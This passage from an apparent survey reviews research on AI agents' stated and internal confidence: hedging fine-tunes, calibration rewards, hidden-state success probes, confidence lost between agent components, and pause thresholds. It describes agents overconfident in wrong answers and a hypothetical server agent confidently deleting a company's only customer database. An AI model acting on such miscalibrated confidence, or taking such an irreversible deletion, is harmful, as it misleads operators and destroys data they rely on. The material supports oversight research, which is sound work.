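2. For each answer, compute the share of the other nine that do not contradict it. This gives 5/9 = 0.56 for duplicates, 2/9 = 0.22 for the database and 0 for the logs.
3. Look up a hedge that people associate with that probability, and put it into the answer. The training set now has six answers calling duplicates "likely", three calling the database "unlikely" and one calling the logs "impossible".
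4. Fine-tune the model on all ten hedged answers.

Because every sample stays in the training set, the model should keep giving each answer about as often as before. It can therefore name an answer and call it unlikely in the same sentence, as one trained model did when it named the wrong director of a film.

Eikema and colleagues trained three models on 5,654 questions. They either had another language model write a hedge into each answer or added the hedge as a separate sentence at the end.

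| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for uncertainty | Trained, hedge woven in | Trained, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The best two scores are slightly above 0.75, the score a model would get by always hedging mildly. The sample answers are more encouraging, since they range from "unlikely" to "certain" and broadly match how much the samples agree. For the largest model, the training lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Generating the data took 15 hours and training a model took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor, so compute is hardly an obstacle.

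But if all ten samples wrongly say that the folder holds duplicates, the model learns to call that certain.

### A failed attempt with Gemma and its rescue

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to compress the information in ten sampled answers into a single stated confidence level. Cacioli sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, for each of 2,000 trivia questions. The training target for the stated confidence was 5% if none of the ten was right, 95% if all were, and in between otherwise.

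Computing the target requires an answer key because it depends on counting right answers, although Cacioli describes it as derived from the model's own sampling and not from an outside judge of correctness. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its samples agree completely, yet the target is 5%. The target therefore measures correctness rather than the model's internal state. This also explains why the count of right answers had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test questions, which no operator could reach by sampling answers to an ungraded question.

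The registered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, most of them with a target of 5%. Nearly every remaining target was 95%, so the model learned to state 95%. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the decision rule Cacioli had fixed in advance, these results required stopping.

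Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, in an unplanned run. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. Almost every rating was now either 5% or 95%. Answers rated 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and answers rated 5% were right 22.3% of the time, so the ratings were still off by 17 or 18 points. An operator who stopped every answer rated 5% would stop half of all answers and catch 77% of the errors, a large improvement on a model that gives nearly every answer the maximum rating. However, accuracy fell again, to 49.7%.

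On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions not used in training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which better confidence ratings are unlikely to explain. The training also changed the answer format, and the shuffled control is a poor comparison because it gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 questions. The study covers one model and one training run.

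### Teaching the model to state a probe's reading

Before any fine-tuning, a probe on Gemma's hidden states reached an AUROC of up to 0.837. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), which shares its code repository with Cacioli's study, trains such a probe to predict from hidden states whether an answer is right, then trains the model to state the probe's output as its confidence. It trains the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

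This target lies between the other two. It comes from the model's hidden states, but through a probe trained on graded answers. It also varies continuously, unlike the mostly extreme targets in the Gemma study.

The eight models tested had 7 to 72 billion parameters, and their stated confidence had averaged about 95% to 99%. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence reached 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over six training runs per model, AUROC was 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B.

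At 70 billion parameters, the method needed a second training stage and closed 66% of the gap. Even this figure comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible ratings, not from the rating it wrote. The researchers recommend using those probabilities wherever the written number fails, but an operator who receives only text can't see them.

The study also supports the idea that the model has the information but that it doesn't reach the rating. Swapping hidden states at the position of the rating carried about 90% of the effect in either direction, while swaps in the middle of the question did no better than chance. Steering, described earlier, corrects the rating at the same late stage without retraining, but it has to be repeated every time the model runs.

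### Rewards that make honesty pay

Reinforcement learning lets the model write an answer, scores it and makes high-scoring responses more likely. For reasoning models the score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer at 99% confidence costs no more than a wrong answer at 10%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that this training makes calibration worse. Its alternative, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

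$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer.

Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. The penalty it can expect is

$$0.6\,(1 - q)^2 + 0.4\,q^2$$

If a model has a 0.6 chance of being right, and its penalty is the squared difference between its stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $y$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), its average penalty is 0.33 if it states 0.9, 0.24 if it states 0.6, and 0.33 if it states 0.3. Whatever the model's chance of being right, stating that chance gives the lowest average penalty. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Without the squaring, the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1, so the model would do best by exaggerating its confidence.

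The reward must also encourage correct answers. If a model states its true chance $p$ of being correct, its expected reward is $p - p(1 - p) = p^2$, which increases with $p$. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

Like the Brier penalty, a logarithmic penalty is proper, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest one, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn exactly 0. The Brier penalty prevents this because it can never exceed 1.

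*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports much better calibration with no loss of accuracy, both on the kinds of questions used in training and on others. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward in a different algebraic form. In their main test on factual questions, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%, while the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166.

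A model that always stated 36% would also have a low ECE, but its Brier score would be 0.358 × 0.642 = 0.230. The trained model's score of 0.166 is lower, so its ratings must also separate right answers from wrong ones.

Guo and colleagues compared the reward with simpler remedies on five sets of factual questions:

| Method | Accuracy (exact match) | ECE | Wrong answers with stated confidence above 0.5 |
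|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Temperature scaling that adapts to each input | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| Fine-tuning on confidence targets from graded answers | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Scoring-rule reward | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Fine-tuning on fixed targets lowered accuracy, as it had with Gemma, but training with the reward did not. Supervised training can use a scoring rule too. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the Brier penalty to the model's whole probability distribution over possible ratings, so the model does not have to imitate a target number.

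Reinforcement learning has a weakness that resembles the failure of the first Gemma experiment. It can only reward ratings that the model produces, and a model that gives 95% almost every time produces few low ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore adds supervised training to change the model's habitual ratings before reinforcement learning begins. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

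Training a model to rate its confidence can also make it check its own work more often. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), a model did so in 20% of its responses after it was fine-tuned on confidence targets, compared with under 1.5% before.

### A marker for risky steps

A rating at the end comes too late if the agent has already run the command. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a second version of their model to write a special marker whenever it is uncertain during its reasoning. The reward depended on the final answer and on whether the marker had appeared:

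| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0.0 |

With these numbers, if the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, leaving out the marker earns $5p - 2(1 - p) = 7p - 2$ on average, and writing it earns $3.5p$. Writing the marker therefore earns more when $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. An operator would want a far more cautious threshold for deleting backups, and would have to retrain the model to get it. If the model gave a numerical rating instead, the operator could choose the threshold without retraining.

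The reward also doesn't depend on where the marker appears. Guo and colleagues found first markers spread over the whole length of the responses, which shows that the model doesn't place them only at the end, but not that each marker appears at the step that went wrong.

Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% after training. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but that whole gain could come from formatting. The untrained model ended only 59% of its responses with a proper answer line, compared with almost 100% after training. If only responses with that line could be counted as correct, accuracy among them was about 30% before training and 28.5% after.

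In a separate comparison of error detectors, the trained system flagged 88% of wrong answers and about 25% of right ones. A probe on the hidden states of the untrained model flagged 86% and 28%. The trained system also used a small probe to decide which markers to count. So the training added little to error detection for an operator who can read hidden states. Its main advantage is that the marker is visible in the text.

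Guo and colleagues then used both signals to decide when the model should look something up and answer again. The same signals could make it abstain instead.

| Trigger | Questions with a lookup | Accuracy (exact match) |
|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0% | 25.9% |
| Always look up | 100% | 28.4% |
| DRAGIN, an earlier method that tracks the model's need for information | 76.8% | 32.7% |
| Trained marker | 61.4% | 40.9% |
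| Trained rating | 48.1% | 41.6% |

Choosing when to look things up matters because the retrieved text can mislead the model. On trivia questions, always looking things up lowered accuracy from 54.8% to 43.0%. But better-timed lookups probably don't explain the whole gain from training. On one set of web-search questions, the model with the trained rating looked something up only 25% of the time and reached 52.4% accuracy, compared with 29.2% for never looking anything up and 25.4% for always doing so. Training may again have helped by changing the format of the answers as well.

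Rating training changed the model's hidden states less than marker training did. The researchers compared the arrangement of hidden states before and after training, on a scale where 1 means identical. After rating training, the arrangement at the position of the rating stayed close to 1 in every layer, even though the model now gave low ratings to many wrong answers. Before training, it had given high ratings to right and wrong answers alike. This fits the finding from probe-targeted training that the information was already in the model. Marker training changed the later layers progressively, so the model seems to have built a new internal state for the marker.

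### New questions and long tasks

Most of these gains hold on new question sets that resemble the original ones. The OLMo 2 13B model that Eikema and colleagues trained scored 0.78 on the kind of question it was trained on, and 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions. Probe-targeted training reached AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.834 on two new factual sets. The evidence that the gains hold on less similar questions is weaker, since Gemma's ratings lost most of their advantage on multiple-choice questions.

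Training can also change the internal measures that researchers use to judge a model's stated doubt. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 confidence scores in six models before and after ordinary fine-tuning on three datasets. Calibration got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. A company that fine-tunes its agent would have to recheck its token-probability thresholds, even if the training had nothing to do with confidence.

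Few studies cover long agent tasks. Guo and colleagues studied only factual questions, and suggest that agents may need different markers for different kinds of failure. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) trains agents that use tools, with a variant of the Brier reward that scores any right answer above any wrong one. But it rewards the confidence that the agent states in its final answer, not in each action. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) observes that earlier reinforcement learning for confidence had calibrated only single outputs, not an agent's eventual success in a long task.

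Even a reward for predicting success would depend on how the developer defines success. If a server agent's task is to free 200 gigabytes, it succeeds even if it frees the space by deleting the only copy of the customer database. An agent whose confidence is perfectly calibrated for that outcome could state 99% just before the deletion.

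## Confidence over long tasks: what agents report and what their internals show

An operator who asks the server agent how sure it is could mean the next command or the whole job. An agent can be rightly 98% sure of each command and still be likely to fail somewhere in a job that takes fifty of them. Long tasks also differ from single questions because the output of every tool enters the text that the agent works from, so later decisions depend on file listings, search results and error messages that the model did not write. Another difference is that nobody can check the result until the job ends.

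Errors in tool results limit what any confidence signal can show. If a file listing is out of date, the agent may be wrong about a folder without being unsure about it, and its hidden states would show nothing unusual. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey that sorts 120 papers by source of uncertainty, estimation method and stage of the agent's work. The most common combination was repeated sampling applied to document retrieval, with 18 papers. Only one paper studied stated confidence in tool use, and none studied it in planning.

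### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time regardless of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of success is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

If each step independently has a 98% chance of success, a 50-step task has a 36% chance. An operator who saw an accurate 98% beside every command would not be shown that the whole job fails almost two times in three.

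Overconfidence also compounds. If the agent states 98% confidence in each step but is right 93% of the time, its stated confidences over 20 steps multiply to 67%, while the true chance that every step is right is 23%. Lin and colleagues saw this in chains of four unrelated questions. Stated confidence in single answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.20, but the product of the four confidences had an ECE of 0.36 to 0.53 as a prediction that all four answers were right.

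Multiplying also assumes that the steps are independent, which they rarely are. Take two steps that each succeed half the time. If they are independent, both succeed 25% of the time. If both depend on whether the agent has found the right folder, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is 50%. If one succeeds exactly when the other fails, the chance is zero. A stated confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases, so calibrated steps don't guarantee a calibrated estimate for the task. The product that always holds uses a different probability for each step:

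$$P(\text{all steps succeed}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{all earlier steps succeeded})$$

Lin and colleagues tested how well an agent's success rates on individual steps predict its chance of making no errors over many steps. They used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores by writing commands. A planner built into the simulation calculates how many steps remain, so the researchers counted a step as correct if it didn't make the remaining plan longer. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would contain no wrong step, but the actual share was 62%. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual share was 27%. The predictions were too low, even though the rates were accurate, because errors clustered in the same runs. But in the chained questions, overconfidence had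 about ten times as large an effect as dependence between answers.

An agent can sometimes repair the damage from a wrong step and still complete its task. In ALFWorld, the first wrong step came on average 35% of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% of the way for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's average stated confidence in that step was 0.86, and Llama's was 0.84. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of Qwen's runs with a mistake and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps spent on recovery, since each run was limited to 50 steps. Harder tasks probably also cause both more mistakes and more failures. Other mistakes, such as deleting a folder, may be impossible for the agent to undo.

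### The chance of success before, during and after a coding task

Asking for the chance that the whole task will succeed avoids the multiplication. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change several files of a real software project and tests check whether the change works. A second agent built on the same model made the estimates. It could read files but not run code, and it based each estimate on the task description alone, part of the first agent's work, or the finished change. Each table cell gives the average predicted chance of success, followed by the AUROC.

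| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
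| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than in an ordinary review afterwards, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. After reading the finished change, it estimated 82%, but the change failed.

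Confidence fell during the work in 71% of runs for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5. These falls were almost equally common in successful and failed runs. For Claude, confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (by 0.46) than in failed ones (by 0.38), so stopping the agent after a sharp fall would have ended successful runs at least as readily as failed ones. Falling confidence improved calibration because the first estimates were too high. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the ECE dropped from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints, while the AUROC stayed at 0.53.

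Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates and roughly doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by almost the same amount on successes and failures (0.11 and 0.12, a difference well within chance), so the instruction lowered them without better separating the two. Recalibrating the original estimates would do the same for less money. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failures than on successes, by 0.18 against 0.05 for Gemini and 0.16 against 0.08 for Claude. The reviewer may have found real faults in the failures, though the sample is too small to be sure. In one task where a one-line fix failed, an ordinary review had given it an 85% chance of being right. When told to look for bugs, the agent noticed that a later part of the program would drop the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

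Agreement between models is also weak evidence that their predictions are right. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When instructed to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### How search and code change stated confidence

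The tools that an agent uses can push its confidence up or down. *The Confidence Dichotomy* tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three set-ups: answering without tools, using a tool because the prompt offered one, and using a tool after reinforcement learning had trained it to do so. The measure was the average stated confidence on wrong answers:

$$\text{MCIP} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{wrong}}} \hat{p}_i$$

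where $\hat{p}_i$ is the confidence stated for answer $i$, and $D_{\text{wrong}}$ contains only the questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups. A model that recognized its errors would score near 0.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool offered in the prompt | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Web search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Web search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
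| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Searching made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. The paper attributes this to search results being noisy but looking like evidence, whereas a program either runs and gives a definite result or returns an error. If this is right, an agent may become too confident if it reads old emails about a backup folder, but is less likely to if it compares the files with a checksum program.

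The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the question type, because the model used search only for facts and code only for mathematics. Its confidence on mathematics also started so high that it had little room to rise. Even after code lowered that confidence, the model stated 87% to 89% confidence in its wrong answers. The measure leaves out right answers, so it can't show whether the model's confidence became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The lower confidence may partly reflect that the model had trouble using the tool, since accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.4% to 48.6% when the prompt merely offered a code tool.

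The paper's proposed reward, described in the previous section, reduced the ECE of search agents by up to 68% and raised their AUROC by up to 17% in relative terms.

### Web research, where low confidence is informative

Stated confidence did better in *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. After a long series of searches, the agent gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. These scores were far too high. When confidence was 90 to 94, the better model was right only 53% of the time. But accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70, and more than twice each model's average when confidence was above 95.

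Ou and colleagues then used the agent's confidence to decide when it should try again. They chose a threshold using a separate set of questions, and had the agent restart until its confidence reached that threshold or it had made ten attempts. If it never reached the threshold, they kept the answer with the highest confidence. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp and the average number of attempts.

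| Method | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% (1) | 29.5% (1) |
| Majority vote of ten attempts | 47.5% (10) | 36.7% (10) |
| Ten attempts, votes weighted by confidence | 52.2% (10) | 38.7% (10) |
| Retry when confidence is low | 52.1% (3.8) | 41.3% (5.7) |
| Retry, and avoid the earlier answers | 54.5% (3.9) | 41.8% (5.7) |

The benefit was less consistent on a Chinese version of the benchmark. For DeepSeek-V3.1, a plain majority vote scored 59.9%, slightly above the best retry method's 59.2%.

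The web research agents probably differed from the coding agents because of what each could see. An agent that has found no page that fits the question has an obvious reason to doubt its answer. The prompt also told the web research agents never to reply that they could not find an answer, so they could report a failed search only by giving a low confidence number. In the coding tasks, a faulty software change can look just like a working one. The server agent could face either situation. It might report low confidence if it found no record of what the folder holds, but a misleading record would look like a good one.

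Retrying also does little harm in web research, since a second search doesn't change the web. The research agent reports its confidence with its final answer, after all the work is done, and by then the server agent would already have deleted the folder.

### Confidence that goes wrong as the run goes on

An operator who wants to intervene during a task needs an estimate of its chance of success at every step. Lin and colleagues asked agents for these estimates and compared them with whether the task eventually succeeded. They also predicted success from only the number of steps taken so far, using a predictor fitted on other runs. The agents answered HotpotQA questions in up to six steps or did ALFWorld chores in up to 50. A positive gap means that the stated chance of success was higher than the actual success rate among runs that reached that step.

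| Model and task | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps | AUROC, stated chance | AUROC, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.10 | +0.29 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.25 | +0.61 | Clearly above 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.12 | +0.42 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.30 | +0.83 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

All four agents were heavily overconfident late in the run, though the late figure for Gemini rests on only 13 readings. Part of the reason is that successful runs in ALFWorld tend to finish early. The easiest type of chore took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. A run still going at step 45 will therefore probably fail, so a stated 80% chance of success deserves much less trust then than at step 5.

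This also explains how counting steps could predict success better than asking the agent. Llama-3.1-8B's stated chance of success ranked runs worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.293, so failing runs usually had higher readings than successful ones. On HotpotQA, most runs had about three steps, so the step count carried little information and the stated chance ranked runs at least as well. An operator has to test which measure predicts success better for each kind of task.

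A single calibration score for the whole run can hide late overconfidence. Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident at first and overconfident later, and the two errors partly cancel when all the readings go into the same bins. Recalibrating all its readings with one curve cut the overall error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. The same correction brought Llama-3.1-8B's error below 0.001 by setting nearly every reading to the average success rate. Like the third signal in the ten-answer example at the start, the corrected readings were well calibrated but could not be used to distinguish good runs from bad ones.

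In ALFWorld, both models underestimated how likely their individual actions were to be correct, and the gap widened towards the end of the run. Late in a run, the same agent could therefore be underconfident about its next command while overconfident about the whole task, so an operator can't use the errors in one estimate to correct the other.

### Predicting success from hidden states

The evidence so far concerns what agents say. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, looked only at internal signals. They ran three open coding models on tasks where the agent writes one command, reads the result and continues for up to ten turns. The tasks included 200 in Bash (the command language of Linux servers), 1,014 SQL database queries and 971 Python problems. Automatic checks decided whether each run succeeded.

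They compared four predictors, all fitted on some of the runs and tested on the rest:

- **Calibrated token probability.** It averages the probability of every token that the agent wrote and converts the average to a chance of success.
- **Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC).** This earlier method summarizes how the token probabilities change over the run, using 48 numbers.
- **Latent Trajectory Dynamics (LTD).** It measures how far and how steadily the hidden state moves between the agent's reasoning, its commands and the results, using 28 numbers.
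- **Action Representation Probe (ARP).** It takes the final-layer hidden state at the last token of each command, just before the command runs, and averages these states over the run. It then compresses the average to 64 numbers and applies a linear probe.

The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

| Predictor | Bash | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated token probability | 0.627 | 0.624 | 0.555 |
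| HTC | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.655 |
| LTD | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.646 |
| ARP | **0.814** | **0.842** | **0.711** |
| Success rate of the agent | 33.5% | 71.3% | 51.0% |

The probe scored 0.16 to 0.22 higher than the average token probability. HTC, which follows token probabilities through the run, achieved more than half of that gain on Bash and SQL and nearly two thirds on Python, so an operator without access to hidden states could still get part of the benefit. In the two smaller models, a hidden-state method always had the highest AUROC, but which one varied. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Bash, LTD reached 0.727, while ARP reached only 0.650, below HTC's 0.698.

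The methods ranked differently on calibration. On SQL with the 14-billion-parameter model, the token probability had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.018, compared with 0.055 for ARP. On Python with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the token probability had an ECE of 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.520, where 0.5 is chance, so it was almost useless as a warning.

The probe may also have learned which tasks are hard. Each model attempted each task once, with randomness turned off, so the study has no good and bad runs of the same task to compare. The training and test runs came from the same benchmark, and the advantage of such probes often shrinks on new kinds of task.

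### Whether the probe works before the task ends

The reported results use finished runs, because ARP averages the hidden states of every command. Mammen and colleagues argue that an operator could also use the probe live, which would allow a person to step in before a deletion. The hidden state at the end of a command exists before the command runs, and applying the probe would take less than 0.05 milliseconds. The main difficulty is the lack of evidence from unfinished runs. The researchers recorded the runs first, recovered the hidden states afterwards by feeding the saved text through the model again, and did not test predictions made from the first few commands.

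After two commands, a probe used during a run would have only two hidden states to average, whereas its training examples were averages over whole runs. It might therefore need training on runs cut off at different points, which is how Boppana and colleagues made their attention probes work partway through a reasoning trace.

A run's total length can also help predict its outcome, but it is unknown until the run ends. In the HotpotQA experiment by Lin and colleagues, adding total length to the step count raised the AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, because runs that used all six steps usually failed. LTD and HTC both use features of the complete run, and an average over all commands could also reflect its length. Mammen and colleagues did not test a predictor based on length alone, so it is unclear how much length contributed.

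Lin and colleagues mention a preprint that uses calibrated hidden-state probes to predict which agent runs are likely to fail and abort them early. They found no study testing whether a probe trained on factual questions would work on an agent's actions.

### Doubt that disappears between components

Many agents consist of several parts that pass work to one another. Suppose one part of the server agent looks for folders that are safe to delete and sends a path to a second part, which writes the command. The first part may have chosen between two folders by a narrow margin, but the second part receives only a path, just as it would if the choice had been obvious. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for cases where an uncertain decision becomes a search query, command or answer that shows no sign of the doubt, and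 the next part relies on it too much.

They argue that the message format causes the loss. Before choosing, the first part assigns a probability to each possible path, but its message can include only the chosen path. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 produce the same message as 0.99 and 0.01. The second part can examine the folder again, but it can't recover how close the first decision was. Better uncertainty estimates at each step don't help unless the messages include them.

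The simplest way for one part of an agent to pass its uncertainty to the next is to add a confidence score to its message. A written explanation could include more detail, but Shi and colleagues think both leave out too much, such as whether the doubt concerns the evidence or the user's intention. The next part could use that information to decide whether to search again or ask the user. The researchers propose passing on information from the hidden states, which could be a probe's score, a few vectors added to the next model's input, or part of the first model's internal state. The richer options require access to both models and a way to make their internal states compatible, and people couldn't read the information passed.

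Their experiment supports part of this. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, wrote a web search query for each HotpotQA question, read the results and answered. The researchers repeated this 20 times per question, computed the semantic entropy of the answers and labeled each question as high or low uncertainty. They then tried to predict the label from four kinds of message: the answer alone, the answer with a score, the answer with a written description of the uncertainty, and the answer with information from the hidden states. Messages with hidden-state information gave the best predictions. Probes on later layers also did better than probes on earlier ones.

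The test somewhat favors hidden states, because the label describes how the same model behaves when it repeats the task. A classifier also stood in for the second part of the agent, so the result shows that the message contained more information, but not that another agent would act on it sensibly. In a separate comparison across several models, giving the receiving model an uncertainty signal reduced its overconfidence.

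### Stated and internal signals on the same runs

None of these six studies records both an agent's stated confidence and a probe's output on the same runs and compares both with whether the runs succeeded. An operator choosing between the two measures would want that comparison.

| Study | Stated confidence | Internal signal | What the signals had to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | Chance of success, from a second agent on the same model | None | Success of the task |
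| *The Confidence Dichotomy* | Confidence in the final answer | None | Correctness of the answer |
| Ou and colleagues | Confidence in the final answer | None | Correctness of the answer |
| Lin and colleagues | Chance of success and confidence in the action, at every step | None | Success of the task, or correctness of the step |
| Mammen and colleagues | None | Token probabilities and hidden states | Success of the task |
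| Shi and colleagues | Score or written description sent with the answer | Hidden states | Disagreement among repeated runs |

Shi and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, since their four messages describe the same runs, but they predict disagreement instead of success. The gap between the probe's AUROC of 0.814 on Bash and Claude's 0.64 on software changes doesn't establish that probes are better, because the models and tasks differ, and the probe learned from hundreds of graded runs while the agents received no feedback on their estimates. In studies that recorded both signals on single questions, probes usually rank answers better than stated confidence does, but the advantage varies in size and is sometimes absent.

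Researchers could fairly compare an agent's stated confidence with its internal state by asking for its chance of success just before each command and saving its hidden state at the same moment. They would use the same past runs to fit a probe on the hidden states and a correction to the stated numbers, then test both on new kinds of task, using only information available at that step. Both would also have to predict success better than the step count, which an operator can get without either method.

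## When an agent should pause: choosing the signal and the threshold

Pausing the server agent takes a few minutes of somebody's time, while a wrong deletion could erase a company's customer records. How confident the agent should be before going ahead depends on both the delay and the potential loss. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) traces this idea to Paek and Horvitz, who in 2000 proposed choosing between acting and asking by expected utility. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same reasoning to today's agents, weighing the expected benefit of an answer against the burden of interrupting the user.

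### The pause rule

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's next step is right, $L$ the loss that a pause would avert if the step is wrong, and $c$ the cost of pausing. Going ahead loses $(1-p)L$ on average, so the agent should pause when

$$(1-p)L > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

With $L = 10$ and $c = 1$, the agent should pause whenever its chance of being right is below 0.9. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost if the agent's confidence is calibrated.

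Asking prevents less of the loss if the person who answers can also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026) shows that an agent should ask when its chance of error is greater than the loss from asking, as a share of the loss from an error, plus the error rate of the answer. If the operator answers wrongly 5% of the time, the confidence below which the agent should ask falls from 0.9 to 0.85. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives much the same threshold for a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one, with an extra term for the computation that an early handover saves.

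Pausing to ask a question can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), users were least likely to notice mistakes in the parts of a plan that the assistant had asked them about. An operator who has just told the agent which folder to delete may read the resulting command less closely.

The rule compares pausing now with going ahead, but an agent can often learn more first. Shaikh shows that waiting can be worthwhile even though new evidence is as likely to lower the agent's confidence as to raise it, because that evidence may settle the matter without a handover. The server agent can list files and compare dates at no risk, so it should pause just before the deletion, the last moment when pausing can prevent the loss.

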